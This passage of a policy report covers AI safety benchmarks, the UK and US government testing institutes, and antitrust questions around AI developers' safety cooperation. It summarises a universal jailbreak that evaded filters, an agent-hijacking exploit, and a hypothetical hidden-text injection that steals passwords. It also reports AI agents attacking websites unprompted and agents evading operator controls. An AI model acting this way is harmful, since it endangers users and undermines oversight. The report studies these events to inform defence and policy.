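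| Good | Half to 1.5 times the reference's rate | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 and up to 3 times that rate | 361 to 720 |
| Poor | More than 3 times that rate | More than 720 |

A model with 300 violating responses has 1.25 times the reference's rate and is graded "good". If MLCommons later adopted a safer reference with only 120 violating responses, the same model would have 2.5 times the reference's rate and drop to "fair". A "good" grade therefore means that a model is about as safe as a decent small model of the time, and it may still give hundreds of harmful answers.

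In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the models graded very good. GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama model were graded good, and none was graded excellent. Google, Microsoft and Mistral also had models on the list, but xAI did not. MLCommons has since added a French version and a trial test of jailbreak resistance. MLCommons can't require developers to take part, so they can release new models without a grade.

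AILuminate 1.0 is also much shallower than the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models. It tests only responses to single messages, so it would miss the sycophancy that emerged only after several turns, and it does not test whether models in control of software will sabotage a task. A public standard has to be cheap enough to run on many models and simple enough for competitors to accept, which probably favours the problems that developers already understand best.

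### What informal cooperation leaves to chance

The 2025 exchange took months, but fewer than the 20 needed for the forum's sharing agreement, largely because the developers had so little to settle. For the same reason, nothing was in place to ensure a second round. Nuclear industry inspectors return to each plant about every two years and can check whether it has fixed the problems they found. Nobody was responsible for repeating the tests on GPT-4.1's successors, although Anthropic published some of its tests, so others can try. MLCommons is better set up for repeat testing because its prompts and graders remain available after the researchers who wrote them move on.

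Voluntary tests cover only the developers that agree to take part, and four of the forum's six members did not. OpenAI and Anthropic, which did, already did a good deal of safety research and were confident enough in their models to let a rival publish the results. A company that expected to do badly had good reason to stay away, and nobody could make it join.

Publication was also voluntary. Both companies used that freedom well by publishing results that favored the other. Anthropic reported that o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models overall, and OpenAI reported that Claude was better at sticking to its instructions. Anthropic says the two exchanged results before publishing to avoid misunderstandings. If a model had done something alarming, however, its developer could have pressed for a delay or refused to take part again. Press accounts of the 2026 plan mention limits on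 access and data but no duty to publish.

### The four measurements

| Measurement | OpenAI–Anthropic exchange | MLCommons AI safety benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| From proposal to founding or adoption | No firm date for the first proposal; agreed in early summer 2025 | No firm date for the first proposal; working group announced in October 2023 |
| From there to working staff, money or legal force | A few weeks at most: existing staff were running tests in June 2025; no legal force | Almost none: the group began inside an existing consortium with participants already named; no legal force |
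| From founding or adoption to the first research output | Early summer to 27 August 2025: about 2 to 3 months | October 2023 to April 2024: 6 months to the trial benchmark; 14 months to AILuminate 1.0 and named grades |
| From that output to companies being bound by it or acting on it | No duty to act; both companies reported improvements in newer models but did not attribute them to the exchange | No duty to take part or to act on a grade; no dated decision to change or hold back a model because of one |

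## Government institutes as research partners in Britain and the United States

Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), regularly get models before release, although no law requires developers to share them. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already on sale.

### Britain's institute and its first results

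The British institute began as a task force, which the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute and launched it at an international summit at Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023. The task force's researchers moved to the institute, so it had staff and money from its first day. It is part of the government's science department, according to its website. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security.

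At Bletchley, leading developers agreed that governments should test their next models before release, but they signed nothing binding. Nearly six months later, Politico reported that most of them had not given the institute a model before release. The institute published its first results on 20 May 2024, covering five models already available to the public. It tested the models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, hacking skills, ability to work as agents and resistance to jailbreaks. Basic jailbreaks worked on all five. The institute did not name the models, so customers could not use the results to choose between them.

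In November 2024 the British institute and its US counterpart published their first joint test of a named model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested the model before its release, so Anthropic could use the findings before launch, but they didn't publish their report until four weeks after the release.

The British institute had about 30 technical staff in May 2024 and grew to more than 100. The US centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That puts the British budget at about $80 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs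 a Second Act*, credit the institute with attracting top technical staff even though it pays less than private companies.

### Findings that needed the developers' help

A developer usually protects a model in layers. The model learns to refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters read the conversation and block anything the model lets through. An outsider who sends a dangerous request and gets no answer can't tell which layer stopped it. To test the filters properly, a tester needs a version of the model that does not refuse. Seeing how the filters reached their decisions also helps the tester find out whether they can be improved.

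OpenAI gave the British institute this kind of access in 2025 for tests of its safeguards against biological misuse. That September, the company reported that it had supplied prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without the usual refusals, and the private reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. The institute sent back more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI fixed some flaws in its software and retrained some of its filters, and the institute then tested them again.

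Anthropic described a similar exchange at the same time, in which government testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many different forbidden requests. It disguised harmful conversations so that the company's filters did not detect them. Anthropic said it redesigned its safeguards against that whole class of attack instead of blocking one version.

The companies wrote both accounts and chose what to include, so the accounts are poor evidence of how often developers act on the institute's findings. They are still more specific than anything the Frontier Model Forum has published about its members' private warnings, because each connects a finding to a change. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, drawing on the science department's annual report, write that tests before release found dozens of vulnerabilities. The number that developers have fixed would show more about the partnership,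 but neither side has provided it.

Some of the AI Security Institute's best-known work needed less help. It ran large experiments on how well AI models persuade people and published the results in *Science*. It has also measured how far models that anyone can download lag behind the leading closed ones at hacking. It found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

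That finding affects how useful early access is. If a test before release shows that a closed model can carry out a new kind of cyberattack, defenders may have only four to seven months before someone can do the same with a free model, whose safeguards users can remove. A report that takes half a year to reach the public could arrive too late to help them much.

The institute also advises ministers directly. It told Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026, when he called for an agreement among G20 countries. The institute would have been much less able to give that advice if its staff had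 not tested frontier models.

### The Alignment Project

Testing models shows where they fail, while alignment research is meant to make them more reliable. Much of this research is done in universities, and in July 2025 the institute set up a fund for it.

The Alignment Project launched with £15 million on 30 July 2025, when the AI Security Institute published *Announcing the Alignment Project*. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* lists the British and Canadian institutes, Britain's public research agencies, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the charity Schmidt Sciences among the first funders. The news site DIGIT reported that the project offered researchers grants of up to £1 million and had up to £5 million in total of cloud computing credits. Private investors could also fund start-ups doing alignment work.

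On 20 February 2026 the project awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. By then OpenAI and Microsoft had joined and the fund had grown to £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about 21 percent of the total. The institute's later account of the first round suggests that the whole sum went to the 60 projects, which would make the average grant about £450,000.

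The first grants came less than seven months after the launch. The Frontier Model Forum's fund, about a third of the size, took slightly longer even without an open competition. The British project advertised on a government grants website and was still faster, probably because it was run by an existing institute whose staff could judge the proposals.

It is still unclear how useful the research will be. The forum's best-documented grant, for the virology test, took 9 to 14 months to produce a result, and the Alignment Project's first grants were only nine months old in late November 2026. A grant also does not entitle a researcher to examine a developer's unreleased models or training runs. This may not matter for theoretical work, but a team studying how reinforcement learning affects a frontier model will still need a developer's permission.

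The Alignment Project also has a conflict of interest, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft help to fund it and the body that runs it is supposed to assess AI models impartially. The Health Effects Institute faced a similar problem with its sponsors, so it had a separate committee review every study. The Alignment Project has many funders, so no single company can halt it by leaving, but the companies' contributions to government safety work are growing. *Budget Bytes*, published by the British technology trade body techUK, describes a national biosecurity programme that will get £165 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value, but the programme could still be hard to run without them.

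### A consortium of 200 and a small testing team

The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In February 2024 the institute announced a consortium of more than 200 organisations, including frontier developers, universities and civil society groups, to help write guidelines for testing models, managing risks and labelling AI-generated content. In August 2024 it signed separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

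The second approach has produced far more evidence about models. By 5 May 2026 CAISI, as the institute was now called, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is about two a month since the first agreements. NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the same day. The earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

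The consortium's contribution is harder to find. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* provides the clearest recent example, reporting that one of the consortium's task groups, which works on monitoring and containing AI agents, gave feedback on a set of ten voluntary practices. NIST, the NSA and CISA issued the practices in October 2026 for handling incidents in which an agent gets around its operator's controls during training or testing. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and advise developers, for example, to confirm that they have contained an agent before letting it resume work.

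A third arrangement falls between the two. In February 2025 the institute agreed to do joint research with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the first result, DualChem, which appeared in October 2026. The government chose the subject, chemistry, and Scale had experts write 600 questions that could have a harmless or a harmful purpose. Scale then tested roughly 30 models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, while the best answered about two-thirds correctly.

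The models' willingness to answer a question didn't depend on how risky or beneficial they judged it to be. This surprised Scale's researchers, who had expected a model to refuse more often when it judged a question to be risky and of little benefit. The models answered most of the questions that they had recognised as potentially dangerous. Developers could use this result, because it suggests that teaching a model to recognise danger is not enough to make it cautious.

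Scale keeps the questions secret so that developers can't train on them. It also hopes to build similar tests for the government in other fields, so it has a commercial reason to present the project as a model for others. (Meta, a frontier developer, bought 49 percent of Scale in June 2025.)

| US arrangement | Began | Industry partners | Documented output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | February 2024 | Companies among more than 200 members | Feedback on guidance, including the ten incident practices of October 2026 |
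| Testing agreements | August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from May 2026 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Joint research with Scale AI | February 2025 | Scale AI | DualChem, after 20 months |

The large consortium was badly suited to testing from the start. A developer can give a few government testers confidential access to an unreleased model, but it can hardly do the same for 200 organisations, some of which are its competitors. The consortium's members can usefully tell NIST whether a guideline makes sense to the people who will have to follow it, but this feedback seldom reveals anything new about how a particular model behaves.

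OpenAI has given the best account of what the bilateral approach can achieve. In 2025 it let the US testers study the design of ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for the user. After the product's launch, the testers found two security flaws that each seemed harmless on its own because of OpenAI's other defences, but they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

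No consortium or law described so far has led a company to respond to a finding nearly as quickly. It helped that this was an ordinary security problem in a single product, which OpenAI could fix without delaying a model or giving up a useful ability. Leaving it alone would also have put OpenAI's own customers at risk. The case shows less about how a developer would respond to a finding that warranted a delay of several months.

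### Changes of government and the end of publication

The US institute's purpose has changed with the administration. The Biden administration founded it to work on safety. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards national security risks and the assessment of foreign AI systems. By October 2026 it had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

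A change of priorities does not necessarily end the research. Biological weapons and cyberattacks were priorities both before and after 2025, and the number of agreements has grown. In June 2026, however, White House officials told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations, though it was to continue testing models and sharing the results within the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials.

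A week before the Journal's report, Trump had signed an executive order that gave much of the work on cyber risks to other agencies. The order sets up a classified process for measuring what models can do in a cyberattack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers. In another voluntary arrangement, developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains.

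The decision to stop publishing drew criticism from the president's own party. In *CAISI Letter*, an appeal to Cairncross and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, the Republican senator Budd (2026) argues that open findings help researchers and companies outside the government. Budd singles out the centre's published work on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including reports from September 2025 and May 2026. The centre did not need an agreement to test these models because anyone can download them. Evaluations of unreleased American models were always less likely to become public, and since June 2026 they have had almost no chance of being published.

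The centre is also too small to absorb much disruption. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the government hired a new director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since filled in. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings the industry disliked. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence, and OpenAI has asked for the centre to get both.

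Outsiders will find it hard to tell who is right. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, even though it agreed to produce them in September after a lawsuit.

### How Britain nearly lost its access

The British institute has had more money and steadier leadership, but most of the models it tests come from American companies. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute regained access after 17 days. If a developer normally shares a model about 30 days before release, a 17-day gap uses up more than half of the testing time.

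It is uncertain how much access the institute lost in practice. The institute said in a letter that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, but British ministers never confirmed a wider loss. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and credited weeks of talks with the US government and the companies. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he also admitted that a country relying on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

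The institute had spent nearly three years building relationships with developers, and a request from a third party was enough to put those relationships in doubt. A British law requiring access would have solved only part of the problem. Britain could forbid a company to sell a model there until the institute had tested it, but the company might then delay the British release or skip it. The US government could also forbid the company to share the model. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the US government had already blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals earlier in the year.

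Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should rely less on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of private AI testers and to do more research on subjects such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. The institute already has free testing software, Inspect, that nobody can take away. Other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States.

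More governments are making their own arrangements. In October 2026 OpenAI signed an agreement with NASK, a Polish state research institute specialising in cybersecurity. A country can sign a bilateral deal like this without waiting for its neighbours or a new law. But Poland, like Britain, is dealing with a foreign company whose home government may have different aims.

### Does early access depend on secrecy?

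Supporters of voluntary testing can point out that, according to NIST, developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. A company has good reason to worry about sharing such a model. It might well refuse if the testers could use a bad result to block a release, or if a competitor could read their report. If testing were required by law, the company would probably send only what the law required, after legal review. Confidential reporting in aviation and INPO's private inspections of nuclear plants rest on similar reasoning.

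Voluntary access also came sooner than legally required access would have. Both institutes had tested an unreleased frontier model and published the results within about a year of their founding. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took longer than that to write its emergency-planning rules after Three Mile Island, even though it moved unusually quickly.

But secrecy in the United States since June 2026 goes well beyond what developers seem to need. Anthropic kept cooperating after the two institutes published their joint results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and so did OpenAI after they published a similar report on its o1 model a month later. Both companies later renegotiated their agreements and carried on. The order to stop publishing came from the White House, and there is no sign that the developers asked for it.

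A law could also guarantee access while protecting confidential material, for instance by letting testers see a model in private and requiring them to publish a summary once the model is on sale. Members of Congress have proposed giving the centre a basis in law, and a House committee approved one such bill in June 2026, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Until a law passes, a developer that dislikes an institute's findings can stop sending it models.

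### The four measurements

| Measurement | UK AI Security Institute | Alignment Project | US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From proposal to founding or adoption | April to November 2023: about 6 months from the announcement of the task force to the institute's launch | No firm date for the first proposal; launched on 30 July 2025 | No firm date for the first proposal; announced in November 2023 |
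| From there to working staff, money or legal force | None: the institute took over the task force's staff and money; no legal power to demand models | £15 million at launch; first grants in February 2026, under 7 months later | 3 months to the consortium and 9 to 10 months to the first testing agreements; no legal power to demand models |
| From founding or adoption to the first research output | November 2023 to May 2024: 6 to 7 months to results on five unnamed models; 12 months to a named model tested before release | Results of the first grants poorly documented | November 2023 to November 2024: 12 months to the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, under 3 months after the agreements |
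| From that output to companies being bound by it or acting on it | No duty to act; OpenAI and Anthropic described changes to their safeguards in September 2025, 16 months after the first results | No duty to use the research | No duty to act; in 2025 OpenAI fixed two flaws within one business day of the centre's report |

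## Antitrust law and the 2026 request for a waiver

A developer faces little antitrust risk when it lends an unreleased model to a government institute, because the institute doesn't compete with it, but more when it cooperates with other developers. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies set common limits on how fast they advance, and asked the US government for a waiver covering some of their safety discussions. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, arguing that the companies had already made an illegal deal.

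### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would cover many ordinary business contracts, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints.

A few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering their possible benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for instance by letting them produce something none of them could make alone. The plaintiff can then reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same thing. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that wants clearer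 protection for joint ventures, calls this analysis expensive, slow and often unpredictable, even for arrangements unlikely to do harm.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a developer and its rivals can each hold back a dangerous model without violating it if they decide independently. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share federal enforcement. State attorneys general and customers can also sue, and private plaintiffs who win normally collect three times their losses.

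### Four kinds of cooperation

Take three invented developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, which sell competing models.

Alder discovers that hidden text on a web page can make its AI agent hand over a user's passwords. It sends Birch and Cedar the text and the filter that now blocks it. Sharing this vulnerability carries a low antitrust risk because the message contains nothing about Alder's prices, customers or plans. The risk would rise if Alder added that it was postponing its next agent until March and asked what the others intended to do.

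Suppose the three companies next put $10 million each into a joint study of how to detect a model that hides its aims. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason. The companies could point out that none of them would have paid for the study alone, and publishing the results would help their case. They would face more legal risk if they also agreed to close their own teams working on the problem. A plaintiff could then argue that the joint study had reduced research, as d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model predicts when spillovers are low.

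The companies then agree on a common test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Each publishes its score and decides for itself how to respond. Standards like this are usually lawful, but they can exclude competitors. If the test required $20 million of computing that only large companies could afford, and the three persuaded cloud providers to refuse any model without a score, a small developer would have good grounds to sue. Competitors have misused safety standards before. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its code.

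Finally, suppose the three agree that if any company's model can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, all of them will stop developing similar models until someone finds a remedy. Birch's model fails the test in August, so Alder cancels its planned September release. Alder's customers lose a product because of an agreement among competitors. That looks like a restriction of output, one of the things the Sherman Act most clearly targets.

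*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) uses a pausing scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how much the antitrust risk depends on the scheme's design. If Alder read about Birch's failure in the news and stopped on its own, there would be no agreement to condemn. If each company signed a separate contract with the same auditor, who ran the tests and ordered the pauses, that would be easier to defend, although one company's failure would still keep another's product off the market. A formal pact between the three companies would be the riskiest. Yet a pause is unlikely to hold unless the companies make commitments, notify one another, check compliance and penalise defectors, and all of these would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

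A court might not condemn such a pact per se. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output. But the Court applied the rule of reason in that case, because college sports teams need some common rules to have games to sell. AI developers would find that argument harder to make, since each can sell its models without its rivals' consent.

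The rule of reason might not protect the pact either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under that precedent, the three developers could argue that their pause improves competition, but probably not that competition is too dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product, though no court has yet said so.

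### Protections that already exist

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984, three years before SEMATECH's incorporation. The act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement also face limited damages. If customers proved that the study by Alder, Birch and Cedar had cost them $10 million, the three would owe $10 million instead of the usual $30 million. The winning side can sometimes recover its legal fees, which discourages frivolous suits.

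Congress extended the act to joint production in 1993 and to organisations that develop standards in 2004, though the 2004 amendment does not give the same protection to the companies that take part in those organisations. Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the act's broad definition of joint research includes theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, so it could cover much AI safety work. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress amend it to allow temporary restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, subject to review.

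Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about a particular plan. They describe what they intend to do, and the department tells them whether it currently expects to challenge it. A review usually takes several months, but it can go faster. In March 2020, the department and the FTC promised to answer requests about public health in the pandemic within seven days of receiving the information they needed.

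One such letter, from 2000, is a close precedent for the vulnerability example. The Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry, wanted its members to share best practices and information about their security weaknesses. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and FTC State that Antitrust is Not a Roadblock*, the department concluded that this would not restrict competition, because the members would discuss only physical and computer security, not prices, purchasing or future products.

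In April 2014 the two agencies gave every industry similar advice, saying in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement dealt with technical material, such as the signature of an attack or a way to block it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further, providing that exchanging such material for cybersecurity purposes would not violate the antitrust laws. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers relevant research shared between AI developers, but would prefer Congress to say so.

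An agency's assurance gives less protection than a statutory exemption. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, agency guidance governs only the agency's own decisions about whom to pursue, although courts may find it persuasive. Even if Alder had a favourable letter from the Justice Department, its customers could still sue.

### Two years without guidelines

Until December 2024, companies could also consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the FTC had issued in 2000. These explained how the agencies weighed a joint project's benefits against its harms. Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* describes the safety zones they set out. The agencies would generally leave a collaboration alone if it and its members together had no more than 20 percent of any market it affected.

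The agencies withdrew the guidelines in the last weeks of the Biden administration without replacing them. Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance* reports that they considered the guidelines outdated because of court decisions since 2000 and advances in computer science and business strategy. They also worried that the safety zones had no basis in the antitrust statutes. Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, then FTC commissioners, dissented, and Holyoak warned that the withdrawal would leave businesses "grasping in the dark".

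Ferguson has since become the FTC's chairman. On 23 February 2026 the two agencies asked for comments on new guidance by 24 April, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment*. They were still working on a replacement in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts what it should contain. None seems to have appeared since, so replacing the old guidance has taken the agencies about two years so far.

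How much the largest AI developers lost is less clear. Together they almost certainly have far more than 20 percent of the market for frontier models, so that safety zone would have been useless to them. The 25 percent threshold that ICLE recommends for research ventures, following a European rule in force since 2023, would also be too low. A second safety zone in the old guidelines covered joint research if at least three other independent groups had the means and the incentive to do comparable work. It might have protected a project between two developers, but not one that included all the leading companies. The guidelines' explanations and worked examples were probably more useful to AI companies than either zone.

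### Amodei's request

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that safety work could no longer keep up with AI's progress, for two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. An extra year or two, if researchers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the danger.

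The essay proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and training. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

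Only the second step raises a serious problem under Section 1. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes him, but it would not have to join the companies' talks.

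The request combines two activities that the law treats differently. Companies already have fairly good protection when they discuss attacks or test results. But a waiver that let them discuss limiting the speed of AI development would not cover an agreement to do so.

Two days after the essay, Sam Altman said OpenAI did not think it needed to wait. The next day Chris Lehane, the company's head of global policy, said it had already been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He compared this to safety cooperation between airlines. The comparison fits joint work on safety problems, but airlines that agreed to postpone new routes or fly fewer planes would clearly be in legal trouble.

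Ferguson replied on 15 September, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." In business, a moat is whatever keeps competitors out. Large developers can afford to comply with complicated rules, and if they could also agree on the pace of progress, none would have to fear being overtaken by the others. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both. Two years earlier he had argued that businesses needed guidelines on cooperating with competitors, so he was objecting to an exemption, not to cooperation in general.

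Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more encouraging. On 17 September he said that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance for AI. He added that anybody from a frontier developer who wanted to discuss a concern "would get a meeting", but that nobody had asked for one so far, as Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports. By October the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than a waiver for conversations, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

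Two former officials also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, said that existing law could deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division at the same time, said that the law did not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security.

### Buist v. Anthropic

The lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, reached a federal court in northern California on 18 September. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok and want to represent all such subscribers in the United States. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Elon Musk's Grok, of agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly, which would leave customers with less for their money. They want triple damages and a court order against the agreement.

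The plaintiffs' evidence is almost entirely public. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' approving replies as acceptance. In the complaint, they say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and they do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

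The plaintiffs are using the request for a waiver as evidence against the companies. They argue that Amodei would not have asked for one unless he knew that the plan was legally risky, and that the companies showed intent by going ahead without it. If courts accept this reasoning, it will discourage companies from asking the government whether their plans are legal, as Woodward invited them to do, because the request will be evidence against them.

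The complaint has obvious weaknesses. Plaintiffs have to allege facts that make an actual agreement plausible, and executives can agree that something would be a good idea without committing their companies to do it. Amodei's essay described the second step as still needing government support. The plaintiffs filed only six days after the essay, which left little time for a slowdown to make anyone's subscription less valuable. They may do better if the companies' joint work turns out to have included promises about release dates. No ruling has come to light, and the case appears to be still pending.

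Even a weak case can be costly to defend. A waiver from an agency offers limited protection, because neither Ferguson nor Woodward could have stopped these four customers from suing.

### An exemption in the defence bill

Congress could stop such suits by writing an exemption into law. Senators Jim Banks (Republican, Indiana) and Adam Schiff (Democrat, California) tried to add one to the defence bill. The effort became more significant as the debate over AI safety grew in Washington, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Because Congress passes a defence bill every year, a short amendment to it can become law much sooner than a separate AI bill, but the faster process leaves less time to define which agreements count as safety cooperation. Congress was still working on the bill in early December, and no exemption had become law.

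Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One asked for "prompt (!)" replies to requests for business review letters. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. That flexibility would suit a fast-moving technology, but agencies can also withdraw guidance and take years to replace it, as with the 2000 guidelines.

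People distrust antitrust exemptions partly because they suspect that large companies will share the benefits of safety work among themselves. Critics have made that complaint about Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools. Releasing the model to everyone would have helped attackers too, so there was a serious argument for choosing the first users carefully. But Anthropic, a private company, decided who they were, and the companies it chose got a head start on competitors it left out.

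Section 1 does not normally prevent a company from choosing its own customers. If the chosen companies had agreed with Anthropic to keep their competitors out, the project would be much harder to defend. An exemption broad enough to protect every arrangement with a safety purpose might protect such an agreement too. Publishing the criteria for joining and letting excluded companies appeal would address much of the criticism without giving attackers access to the model.

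### Has antitrust law delayed any research?

Felstead's argument does not depend on safety cooperation being illegal. A developer's lawyers may advise against a project even if it would probably survive in court, because the company could face years of litigation, follow-on class actions and state prosecutors whom federal guidance does not bind. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, also gave the lawyers some cause for concern in April 2026. He said that his staff talked "every single day" about whether AI companies' collaboration and information-sharing might break the law, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*.

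Current and former officials on the other side say that the law already permits genuine safety work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller also finds that companies have more room to coordinate than the argument over a waiver suggests.

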